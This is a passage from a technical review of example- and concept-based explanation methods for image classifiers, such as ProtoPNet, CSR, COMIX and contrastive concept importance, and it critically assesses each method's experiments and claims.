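CSIM is a new similarity measure, whereas the July method explains an existing one. With orthonormal concepts and the dot product, the products uₖu′ₖ are exactly half the importances from the removal method. Real concepts overlap, so this relation is no longer exact. In the regression test with 500 concepts, the products gave an R² of 0.88 for cosine similarity and 0.85 for Euclidean distance, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 for the removal method.

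The researchers tested CSIM on photographs of clothes by comparing each picture with an altered copy. A good measure should stay close to 1 if the garment is the same. CSIM gave 0.995 after a horizontal flip, 0.953 after a shift and 0.917 after padding, but only 0.051 for random noise and 0.069 for a plain white image. It also gave 0.997 when they removed all colour and 0.956 when they inverted the colours, which the researchers attribute to DINOv3's embeddings. Someone searching for a red dress could therefore get a grey one with an almost perfect score, and the list of shared concepts would not show that the colours differ.

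Users can also give each concept a weight. Two kinds of garment should become more similar when users give zero weight to the concepts that distinguish them, and less similar when users keep only those concepts. The table shows the average CSIM for pairs from a second collection of clothes, which was not used to train the autoencoder.

| Garments compared | Unweighted | Distinguishing concepts removed | Only distinguishing concepts kept |
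|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and plain | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Floral and striped | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| V-neck and crew neck | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Slim and pleated | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The weights had the intended effect, although ignoring necklines made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that patterns and other features dominated those comparisons. For the flamingo, setting the weight of water to zero would give a CSIM of 0.95 for A and 0.89 for B, so A would become the nearest neighbour. Weights can make the choice of neighbour better reflect the concepts a classifier uses, if someone knows which concepts it ignores.

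Zaigrajew and colleagues changed a concept inside the query instead. Starting with a photograph of an Irish police vehicle, they displayed the eight strongest concepts for it and its neighbours in CLIP. The first neighbour was another Irish police vehicle, and the second a British one. They then raised the coefficient of the concept "germany" from 0.3 to 20, turned the result back into an embedding and searched again. The original photograph was still the closest match, but a German police vehicle was now second.

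This is good evidence that the direction is related to Germany and that it affects CLIP's similarity. It is weaker evidence about the original neighbours, because this autoencoder produces coefficients above 15 only 21 times in the whole ImageNet validation set, so the changed query was unlike almost any real image. The display of eight concepts is also only a rough explanation, since it selects concepts by activation rather than by their effect on the similarity and leaves out about 99% of the active ones.

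### Searching by sparse fingerprint

Another option is to restrict the search to a few concepts, so that a short list contains everything that determined the result. Wesp and colleagues call an image's few strongest concepts and their coefficients its sparse fingerprint, and retrieve the images with the most similar fingerprints. A two-concept fingerprint would represent the flamingo by feathers and water, and its red plumage would not affect the search.

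They tested this on 909,873 two-dimensional images from CT and MRI scans. The concepts came from BiomedParse, which specialises in medical images, and the general-purpose model DINOv3. For each of 1,000 test images, they retrieved the five best matches by fingerprint and measured how similar these were to the test image in the full embedding.

| Concepts in the fingerprint | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
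|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Search with the full embedding | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Five concepts preserved 97.7% of the retrieval quality for BiomedParse and 92.8% for DINOv3. The BiomedParse figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single concept already scored 0.93. Perhaps most of BiomedParse's embeddings are similar to each other. A score for randomly chosen images would show whether this is so, but Wesp and colleagues don't give one.

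DINOv3's concepts also seemed easier to describe. A vision-language model described 100 concepts from each image model, and a separate run of the same model tried to pick the right description for each concept from five options. It picked correctly for 83 of the DINOv3 concepts and 70 of the BiomedParse ones, compared with 20 expected from guessing. When the researchers searched by text for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, the DINOv3 concepts led to abdominal images and the BiomedParse concepts led to chest images.

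The scans contained no pathological cases, and no medical experts judged the results. A doctor would mostly want to find earlier patients with the same disease, and five concepts may well not be enough for that. A small lesion might change the embedding only slightly and so never appear among the strongest concepts.

### Neighbours on the same side of the decision boundaries

In 2021, Lam and colleagues instead took the classifier's decisions into account when choosing neighbours. Their method, Representative Interpretations, searches for a region of the embedding space that contains the input and as many other images as possible, but hardly any that the classifier assigns to a different class.

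The edges of the region are linear boundaries. Each comes from one sampled image and marks where, judging by the classifier's behaviour around that image, its two highest class scores would be equal. The method samples 50 boundaries and starts with none of them. It then adds one at a time, preferring boundaries that exclude many images of other classes and few images overall. To rank the images inside the region, it calculates

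distance = Σ |w · a − w · a′|,

where the sum runs over the chosen boundaries and w is the direction at right angles to each.

Suppose the only boundary for the flamingo has the direction (2, 1, 0). The flamingo's value is 5, A's is 6 and B's is 2, so A is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 3 for B. Water has no influence here because it does not help to separate the two classes, but it can affect which neighbours are chosen by overall similarity.

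Lam and colleagues tested the method with VGG-19 networks on pictures of pets, faces, retinas and food. In their case study of a face classified as "female", the four best matches were all adult women, and the heatmaps consistently marked the eyes and eyebrows. An ordinary search by Euclidean distance also returned a baby, which they count as a failure of that search. But the network had also classified the baby as female with a high score, so an odd neighbour like this may be what someone auditing the network needs to see.

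They also reused the heatmap weights from one image on new images, kept only the 20% of pixels that the resulting heatmaps marked as most important, and measured how far the class score fell. On the faces it fell by 12.7% on average, compared with 23.0% for Grad-CAM. On the retinas the average drops were 12.6% and 35.3%, with 14.1% for another heatmap method. The differences were small for pets and food.

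These results support the idea that the network classifies images in one region in the same way, at least approximately. Because the method samples only 50 boundaries, a region can still combine images that the full network separates. The method also has no concepts, so the viewer has to infer the shared reason for the classification from heatmaps, which are ambiguous. It shows only images from the predicted class, so the viewer can't compare neighbours from several candidate classes.

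### Neighbours generated from an expert's concepts

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) compares a new photograph with generated pictures of concepts instead of training images. The researchers asked an entomologist which features distinguish five species of wild bee, and he named three, roughly "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown". An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then produced pictures for each description. CoProNN computes the classifier's embeddings of these pictures and of some unrelated random images, and finds the ten nearest to the photograph. If six show fuzzy orange bees, three show shiny brown ones and one is random, fuzzy orange scores 0.6, shiny brown 0.3 and striped yellow 0. Users see the concepts that reach a threshold, 0.4 in the user study, with an example picture.

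In this design the neighbour is the concept visualisation, and its meaning is clear because an expert chose the words for it. But the method can only find concepts the expert thought of. If the classifier recognised a species by the flowers it visits, the generated bee images would not show this. The concepts also share the same ten neighbour places, so one can displace another. The species *Andrena bicolor* is both fuzzy orange and shiny brown, and CoProNN tended to find only one of the two.

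Chiaburu and colleagues compared the scores with the features each class actually has. CoProNN's scores matched these features better than those of two older concept methods for four of the five bee species. For five easily distinguished ImageNet animals, its cosine similarity was above 0.9 for all five, though one of the older methods did slightly better on four of them. This test assumes that a good classifier uses the features an expert would use. A classifier that relied on other features could still place its photographs near the right generated pictures, so the explanation would look correct without being faithful.

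The CoProNN paper also includes a user study, which the recent work on similarity lacks. Participants identified the species in ten photographs with the help of the classifier's predictions, two of which were wrong. The 34 people in the analysis who also saw CoProNN's explanations got 8.24 right on average, and the 41 who saw only the predictions got 8.05. With standard deviations of 1.28 and 1.64, such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

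People with explanations accepted 16 of 68 wrong predictions (23.5%), compared with 24 of 82 (29.3%) in the group without them. The researchers conclude that explanations help users spot errors, but these counts are too small to support that conclusion. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked wrong predictions for which the explanation fitted the wrongly predicted species. Participants could notice the error only by comparing the concept with the bee in the photograph.

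## Classifiers that match image parts to reference parts

The neighbour methods and PCX explain a prediction after the classifier has made it, so finding neighbours or fitting PCX's class prototypes (typical patterns of concept use) does not affect the prediction. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018; presented at a conference in 2019) instead built the comparison into the classifier. Their network, ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network), scores a class by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images.

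### ProtoPNet and its part prototypes

A part prototype is the embedding of one small piece of an image, such as a bird's head. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, with one embedding for each.
2. For every prototype, the network computes the distance d to each of the 49 embeddings and converts it into a similarity.
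3. It keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype. The position where this occurs is the matched part.
4. It multiplies the similarities by the weights of a class and adds them up to get the class score.

The similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps s finite when the match is perfect. A squared distance of 0.82 gives a similarity of about 0.8, and one of 2.86 gives about 0.3. Suppose these are the flamingo's similarities to a beak prototype and a wing prototype, and the weights are 1.5 and 1.0. The score for "flamingo" is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.5. In one of Chen and colleagues' real examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of its species, and the wing had one of 4.392 to a wing prototype.

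Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the CUB-200 bird images in three stages, with ten prototypes per species. The first stage adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that every training image has a part close to a prototype of its own class and no part close to the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding of a real patch from a training image of the same class. The third adjusts the weights between prototypes and classes, pushing those that connect a prototype to other classes towards zero. Without this last stage, the network could classify a bird as a flamingo because it does not look like a heron.

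After the second stage, the patch the viewer sees is the one the network uses in its calculation. Replacing the prototypes could change some predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, the lead has to be almost 14 points, so the guarantee is of little use for close decisions between similar species.

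ProtoPNets lost little accuracy. On cropped bird photographs, those built on six networks were 76.1% to 80.2% accurate, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the ordinary versions of the same networks. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the six improved.

ProtoPNet uses the same picture as both the concept visualisation and the reference example. For an image of a flamingo, a viewer can see that the beak matched the beak of a particular training bird and how much this added to the score, but not whether a similarity of, for example, 0.8 is usual for flamingos. PCX was designed to show this.

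### Why the best match may not explain the class

The class score depends on all the prototypes, but a viewer usually sees only those with the highest similarities. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead, using a hypothetical network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first bird | Similarity, second bird |
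|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Score for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

The best match is the royal beak in both cases, with a similarity of 8, but the network classifies the second bird as an emperor penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would be identical for the two birds.

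Soria and colleagues propose showing enough matches to guarantee the prediction. For the first bird, adding the similarities to the two emperor prototypes, 1 and 3, would be enough. Even if the belly prototype had a similarity of 8 and the royal crest prototype had one of 0, the royal penguin would still have the higher score, 120 to 96. A complete explanation may therefore have to include poor matches with another class's prototypes, which a list of the best matches leaves out. Such a list can also become long when a network has thousands of prototypes.

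### Concept-based Similarity Reasoning for medical images

ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names, so although most people can recognise a bird's head, it may be hard to tell what two matched patches of a chest X-ray have in common. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a network called CSR, whose concepts are findings that people have labelled in the training images, such as "lung fluid" or "enlarged heart". Each prototype therefore has a name, but CSR cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled.

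The researchers build CSR as follows:

1. They train a network to predict which findings an image shows. For each finding, this also produces a map of the regions that count as evidence.
2. For each image and finding, they average the embeddings of all grid positions, with more weight on the regions that the map marks.
3. They learn a set of prototypes for each finding (100 in the main experiments), while pulling embeddings of the same finding together and pushing those of different findings apart.
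4. They replace each prototype with the nearest of the embeddings from step 2 and record which training image it came from.
5. They train a simple final layer to predict the disease from the similarities to all the prototypes.

CSR has 100 prototypes for each finding and, for a new X-ray, displays only the best match. The display has three parts: a map of where the X-ray resembles the prototype, the prototype's source image with the corresponding region highlighted, and the similarity score. The reference is therefore more specific than ordinary concept exemplars, which are the same for every image. If the patient has fluid low in the left lung, the reference can be an earlier X-ray with fluid in a similar place. The final layer uses all 1,400 similarity scores for the 14 findings, but the display includes only 14 of those scores, so Soria and colleagues' objection applies here too.

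A doctor can intervene in three ways. Before CSR is used, they can look through the source images and discard prototypes that show a shortcut instead of the finding. When reading an X-ray, they can reject a finding, which sets all its similarities to zero. They can also draw positive boxes around regions CSR should focus on and negative boxes around regions it should ignore. CSR multiplies the similarities by 1 inside a positive box, by 0 inside a negative box and by a constant (0.2 in the experiments) elsewhere.

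Suppose the map for "opacity" has a value of 0.9 at the edge of the picture and 0.6 in the left lung. CSR uses the maximum, 0.9. If the doctor draws a positive box around the lung, the value at the edge falls to 0.18, so the score becomes 0.6, the value in the lung. The box only lowers similarities outside it, and it does so for all findings, so the doctor doesn't have to specify what is in the box.

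Huy and colleagues illustrate this with an X-ray that CSR classified as pulmonary oedema because of apparent lung fluid and an enlarged heart. The doctor marked the region with the supposed fluid as irrelevant, drew a positive box around an opacity on the left and rejected the enlarged heart. CSR then changed its prediction to tuberculosis.

The researchers tested CSR on two collections of chest X-rays, TBX11K and VinDr-CXR, and on skin images from ISIC. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes. The last column shows how often the strongest point of the explanation fell inside the region experts had marked as tuberculosis. Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts, then use only these to predict the class. PIP-Net is a later part-prototype network.

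| Method | TBX11K | VinDr-CXR | ISIC | Strongest point in marked region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 94.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 60.9% |
| CSR after a doctor's review | 94.0 | – | – | 79.5% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 88.6 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 55.1% |
| PIP-Net | 94.0 | 45.1 | 69.9 | 19.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 94.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 | 8.8% |

On TBX11K, ProtoPNet was almost as accurate as CSR, but its most important match was rarely at the site of the disease, so a classifier can evidently compare images part by part and still use the wrong parts. In the doctor's review, discarding 14 of the 1,400 prototypes raised the share of explanations in the right place from 60.9% to 79.5% and lowered the F1 score by 0.4 points. Huy and colleagues suggest that some of CSR's original accuracy may have come from shortcuts.

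Corrections during use helped much less. A medical student could intervene when the two highest class probabilities were within 0.3 of each other. The F1 score rose from 94.4 to 94.7 with boxes, to 95.1 with rejected findings and to 94.9 with both. The experiment gives little evidence about how useful these corrections would be in a clinic, because it involved only one medical student and the differences were so small.

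### COMIX: matching one feature at a time

In *COMIX*, Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) treat each number in a photograph's embedding as a feature and match it with the training images in which that feature has the most similar value. They use a B-cos network, whose entire calculation for a given image reduces to one matrix multiplication, so they can trace every feature exactly to pixels in both the input and the training images.

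COMIX first finds the training image whose whole embedding is nearest to the input's, and uses that image's class as a provisional label. It then selects the M features that best indicate whether an image belongs to this class, which it calls class-defining features. For each feature, it finds the K training images with values closest to the input's. Each of these images counts as a vote for its class, and COMIX predicts the class with the most votes.

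Suppose the provisional label is "flamingo", the class-defining features are feather, red plumage and water, and K is 3. The feather matches are two flamingos and a heron, the red-plumage matches are two flamingos and a parrot, and the water matches are one flamingo and two herons. "Flamingo" wins with five votes, against three for "heron" and one for "parrot". The viewer can see which features produced the votes for "heron", which an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier does not show.

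The matches also show the feature about as strongly as the input does, whereas concept exemplars usually show extreme cases. This helps if the feature is clearly present, but if it is nearly absent, the closest training images will be others that lack it, and their highlighted regions may mean little.

Using more features or neighbours gives more votes but a longer explanation. With ten features and five neighbours, a viewer would have to look at 50 matches. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and conciseness. They also tried measuring the distance over all the class-defining features at once. This may improve accuracy, but the decision then no longer follows from individual matches.

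The next table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of COMIX, the B-cos network it is based on, and a vote among the three nearest neighbours in the whole embedding.

| Dataset | B-cos network | Whole-image neighbours | COMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.3 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| CUB-200 birds | 79.2 | 79.0 | 74.1 |
| Cars | 86.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
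| ImageNet | 77.8 | 75.2 | 74.3 |

COMIX scored about five points lower than the B-cos network on the birds and 3.5 lower on ImageNet, but slightly higher on cars and CIFAR-100. The bird result suggests that matching single features can lower performance when the classes are very similar.

The researchers' claim that the explanation fully represents the decision seems too strong, because the provisional label determines which features can vote, and that label comes from a comparison of whole embeddings that the matched regions do not show. They also prove that two images with the same explanation must receive the same prediction, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label. One of their own examples does not meet this assumption, since seven of the matches for a Bombay cat were Bombay cats and the eighth was a boxer dog.

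COMIX had mixed results in pixel tests. When the researchers added pixels to an image in order of importance, COMIX scored 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the best heatmap method. When they deleted pixels, COMIX did slightly worse than all the heatmap methods in the comparison. They took the heatmap figures from an earlier paper, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the methods.

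COMIX can take its references from a trusted collection instead of the training images, which is useful in practice. For example, a hospital could use only cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

### Prototypes that are averages or generated pictures

ProtoPNet compares patches of a fixed size, which may be too small for a car's front grille and too large for a bird's eye. *Beyond Patches*, a 2026 conference paper by Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, proposes PCMNet, which learns flexible regions that recur across images, such as lights or wings. PCMNet clusters the embeddings of each part within each class and uses the average of each cluster as a concept. For a Dodge Durango, these concepts included "lofty fenders", "shiny metal grille" and "square-shaped lights". A layer with few non-zero weights then computes class scores from the input's similarity to the concepts.

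PCMNet's concepts are averages, so no single training patch is identical to the reference used in the calculation. The viewer instead sees the training images that activate the concept most. The class score also includes features from outside the learned parts, so the displayed concepts account for only part of the score.

PCMNet was more accurate than ProtoPNet on cars (90.2% vs. 84.5%) and birds (85.1% vs. 81.5%), but it needed 3,092 concepts for 196 car models. Merging similar concepts reduced the number to 1,657 and the accuracy to 86.2%. With 454 concepts, the accuracy was only 74.7%.

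*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, explains an existing classifier without changing its predictions. It is designed for cases where the training images are unavailable, for example because they are confidential. It uses an image generator, FLUX, to produce the prototype pictures.

The method first recombines the numbers in the embedding so that each new channel matches a single concept as closely as possible. It reverses this change in the final layer, so every prediction stays the same. It then adjusts the instructions to the generator until the pictures activate one channel strongly and the others weakly. This is measured by purity, the channel's highest activation divided by the length of the embedding at that position. If the embedding there is (3, 0, 4), the purity of the third channel is 4/5 = 0.8.

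Borycki and colleagues describe the method as absolutely faithful because the predictions do not change. This shows that the recombined classifier is equivalent to the original, but not that the generated pictures show what a channel responds to in real photographs. The generator starts from the class names and adds what it has learned about how those classes look. The researchers acknowledge that it may fail on concepts it was not trained on and that specialised fields would need their own generators. Anyone working with confidential medical images would therefore first have to train a generator on other medical images.

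In the *ProDG* user study, participants saw two sets of prototypes for an image and chose the one that matched it better. On ImageNet, they were right 73% of the time with *ProDG*, 57% with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent, which both take their prototypes from real images. The study used only three images from ImageNet and three from CUB-200, and the paper does not give the number of participants.

Participants also ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the model's decision. *ProDG* came first with an average rank of 1.85 (lower is better), ahead of InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper reports that *ProDG*'s rank differed significantly from InfoDisent's but not from EPIC's. This can't be right if the test compares differences in average rank with one threshold, because the difference from EPIC is larger. The study suggests that people can use generated prototypes but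 doesn't establish that they prefer them to real ones.

### Whether the matched parts look alike

ProtoPNet's explanations are useful only if parts with similar embeddings also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption and its converse.

In a first experiment, researchers took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. The classifications stayed correct, but the prototypes matched different parts of the photographs. For example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the noisy one, with an even higher similarity.

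In the second experiment, they heavily compressed the training images of half the species as JPEG files and trained new ProtoPNets. They then compared compressed and original versions of test images of these species. The two versions look almost the same to people, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the originals. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, which a viewer would not have noticed when shown one bird's head matched with another.

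The compression experiment seems more worrying for ordinary use, because someone has to design the invisible noise. Images from two hospitals could easily differ in compression or in the scanner used, and a doctor looking at matched patches might not notice. Hoffmann and colleagues report that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Other researchers have tried to make the matches more precise. The embedding at a grid position can depend on a much larger region than the patch shown. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) limits this region by using a shallower network, which reportedly reduces accuracy very little. This makes it clearer which pixels influenced a match, but not which of their properties did, and the paper acknowledges that human studies are still needed. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable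 Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype without changing ProtoPNet.

Automatic tests can check whether a prototype always matches the same body part and whether this changes when someone alters the image. But they require images with labelled parts, and only one of the five datasets in *OPAL* (2026), the CUB-200 birds, has them. Even a prototype that always matches heads might do so because of traces of image compression. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, still describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. In an example it shows, a classifier gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to parts that may not look alike to people.

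### Whether a match is necessary for the prediction

A second criticism is that a convincing match does not show that the classifier needed it. *Bi-ICE* (2024) argues that prototype methods usually rely on examples that look right and do not test systematically whether the prototypes are necessary. It introduces a classifier that predicts from concepts, measures their contributions and locates them in the image. The paper proposes adding and removing concepts, and changing the image itself, for instance by recolouring a bird's body, to see whether the concepts and the prediction change accordingly.

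In ProtoPNet's defence, its matches are terms in the class score, so anyone can calculate what the model would predict without them. Suppose "flamingo" scores 1.5 and the next-highest class, "heron", scores 0.9. Removing the beak match lowers the flamingo score to 0.3 and changes the prediction, so that match was necessary. The wing match also contributed, but it wasn't necessary, because removing it lowers the score only to 1.2 and the prediction stays the same. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion tests is weak here, because the class score is a weighted sum.

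Alehdaghi and colleagues ran such a test on several prototype networks, so the criticism no longer applies to the whole field. On the bird images, removing the most important prototype lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, and removing the top five lowered it by 75.5. For PCMNet, the drops were 54.3 and 89.8 points.

Alehdaghi and colleagues interpret a larger drop as greater faithfulness. A viewer who sees only PCMNet's top concept does learn more about what the prediction depends on, but ProtoPNet's small first drop may only mean that several of its prototypes are redundant. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to concentrate on the single most distinctive region unless training prevents it. If three prototypes all match the flamingo's beak, removing one changes little, even though the beak is essential.

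Removing a prototype also can't show which property of the matched patch was important. In the compression experiment, deleting the head prototype would have lowered the score, seeming to confirm that the network recognised the head. Changing the image reveals more. Hoffmann and colleagues discovered the problem by removing the compression while leaving the bird's head unchanged, which is essentially the kind of test *Bi-ICE* recommends.

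## References from rival classes

In the ProtoPNet example, whether the beak match was necessary depended on the score for "heron" as well as the score for "flamingo". Contrastive explanations address this kind of comparison by explaining why the model chose one class over a rival, which may be a class the viewer has in mind or one the model nearly chose. These explanations can be short. In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025) give the example of a teapot that might have been a vase. Mentioning the spout may be enough to explain why "teapot" was chosen over "vase", even though it does not fully explain why the object is a teapot.

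### Why examples from the predicted class tend to confirm it

A search limited to the predicted class returns an example even when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a heron for a flamingo, the search finds the flamingo photograph that most resembles this heron, perhaps a pale bird in the same pose. The viewer sees a good match and cannot tell that a photograph of a heron would have matched better. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment with bird species in which people who saw such examples accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions.

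Concept lists have the same weakness, because a concept that supports the predicted class may support its rival just as much. One could compute the PCX difference from a heron prototype as well as from a flamingo prototype, but most concept explanations cover only one class.

### Dividing the lead between concepts

At the last layer, the contrast is a subtraction. If P is the predicted class and Q the rival, concept k adds

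uₖ (vₖ · w_P − vₖ · w_Q)

to the lead of P over Q. The table does this for the flamingo, with invented contributions for "heron".

| Concept | Contribution to "flamingo" | Contribution to "heron" | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| feather | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| red plumage | 1 | −2 | +3 |
| water | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| **Total** | 10 | 8 | +2 |

Water supplied half of the evidence for "flamingo" in the ordinary explanation, but in the comparison with "heron" it counts slightly against "flamingo" because it is stronger evidence for "heron". Feathers support both classes equally. Red plumage had the smallest share in the ordinary explanation, but without it "heron" would have scored higher than "flamingo".

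Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply this idea to a ResNet-50 in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, using ten concepts per class, extracted as in CRAFT. They compute the effects with Integrated Gradients, which gives the same result as the subtraction at this layer. They also show the two contributions separately, so a viewer can distinguish shared evidence, such as feathers, from evidence that raises one class and lowers the other.

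Their main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general hardly affected the choice between the two breeds. Another strongly favoured the foxhound, even though it came from the beagle's set of concepts. When they compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts favoured the beagle.

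Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts changed the lead more than removing two random ones. It also tended to change the lead more than removing the two most important concepts for the predicted class, especially when the concepts favoured the rival. This is not very surprising, since the ranking is based on the lead. The test mainly shows that the ranking holds despite errors in the factorisation, and the researchers advise caution about the exact values.

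The method shows no reference examples from the rival class, because its concepts come only from the predicted class. When a concept favours the foxhound, for example, the viewer sees only crops chosen to explain beagles and has to imagine what the corresponding part of a foxhound looks like.

A related approach looks for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for all such sets, using concepts defined in words with the help of CLIP. In the flamingo example, red plumage alone is such a set. Without it, "heron" would win by 10 to 9, whereas removing feathers, water or both would leave the prediction unchanged. This search can find concepts that matter only in combination, which a list of separate effects can hide. But the prediction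 may change to any other class, so the explanation does not necessarily show why the model chose "flamingo" over "heron". Canizales and colleagues also note that erasing one concept can in practice alter the others.

### Comparing concepts with a similar image from the rival class

Kaidashova and colleagues do include a picture from the rival class. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 to distinguish teapots from vases, using about 600 training images of each. To explain why the network classified an image as a teapot, their method works as follows:

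1. Compute the embeddings of all test images that the network classified correctly.
2. Find the vase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the teapot.
3. Use Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, to compute how relevant each neuron was to the prediction for each image, and rank the neurons.
4. Remove the concepts that the two images share.
5. List the remaining ones in a sentence of the form "a teapot instead of a vase, because it contains these concepts and does not contain those".

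The contrast is more useful when the vase resembles the teapot. A tall glass vase would differ from a teapot in many ways, but a round ceramic one with a handle may differ mainly in having no spout.

Suppose the top concepts are spout, handle and lid for the teapot, and handle, round body and flowers for the vase. Removing the shared handle leaves the explanation that the image contains a spout and a lid but no round body or flowers. In the evaluation, the researchers compare concepts within one range of relevance at a time, so "does not contain" seems to mean only that a concept is missing from that part of the ranking, and the teapot may well have a round body. Removing shared concepts can also lose information, because a handle might be far better evidence for a teapot than for a vase. The subtraction in the flamingo table would keep this difference.

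The researchers measured simplicity by the number of concepts in an explanation. They divided each ranking into four ranges that each account for a quarter of the total relevance. The median lengths were about 17, 40, 78 and 100 concepts, from the most to the least relevant range. They conclude that highly relevant concepts produce simpler explanations, but this largely follows from how they defined the ranges. The first range contains a few strong concepts and the last contains a great many weak ones, so two images can differ in more concepts in the last range. Even a median of 17 concepts is long compared with a single-concept explanation such as "it has a spout".

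The researchers tested robustness by altering the images and checking whether the explanations stayed the same length. Turning the images upside down changed the length significantly only in the least relevant range, while rotating them by just 10 degrees changed it significantly in at least two ranges. Adding noise changed it significantly in all four, but the direction is unclear because the explanations are described as shorter in the paper's results and longer in its discussion.

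Length is also a weak measure of robustness, because an explanation that replaced all 17 of its concepts with 17 others would count as perfectly stable. Kaidashova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which concepts changed, and they leave a study with people to future work.

### Joining the crops for a class into one image

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) test automatically whether the crops in an explanation contain what the model needs. They first extract six concepts for a class:

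1. Collect up to 60 images that the model assigns to the class.
2. At a chosen layer, compute how much each grid position contributed to the class score. Set the activations at positions with a negative contribution to zero, and multiply the others by their contribution.
3. Factorise the result into six non-negative concept directions.
4. For each direction, search 50,000 images for the crop whose activations are most similar to it.

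This method weights the activations before extracting concepts and treats all six concepts as relevant, whereas CRAFT extracts concepts first and then scores them. In their test, Herdt and Otero Baguer stack the six crops into one tall image and check whether the model assigns it to the class. In a stricter version, they take crops only from images that the model assigned to other classes. For "basketball", the crops came from images classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, in two cases, a volleyball. The model classified the combined image as a basketball.

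The table shows the share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that passed. The "robust" network was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input.

| Network | Layer | Crops from any image | Crops from other classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | last convolutional | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34 | last convolutional | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, robust | last convolutional | 72.8% | 42.9% |
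| ResNet-50 | earlier | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34 | earlier | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | earlier | 22.0% | 14.0% |

Guessing would succeed for one class in a thousand, so the crops contain evidence that the model uses for the class. The stricter version also rules out the explanation that each crop simply shows a recognisable piece of the right object from a correctly classified photograph.

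But passing does not show that all six concepts matter. If a crop of an orange, pebbled surface were enough for the model to predict "basketball", the other five crops could show almost anything. Passing also does not show that the model relies on the same combination in ordinary photographs, which look very different from a stack of crops.

Averaging probably explains some of the success at the last convolutional layer. A ResNet only averages and adds after this layer, so the embedding of the combined picture is roughly the average of its crops' embeddings. The method chose each crop because it resembled a direction that had contributed to the class score, so the average should usually favour the class.

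The test involves no people, so it cannot show whether a viewer would see in the crops what the model responds to. Herdt and Otero Baguer point out that the method could also be seen as a way to generate adversarial examples, inputs that fool a model. The lower pass rates of the robust network fit this interpretation. They also warn that the last layer, which does best in the test, may give explanations that are harder to understand than those from the earlier layer.

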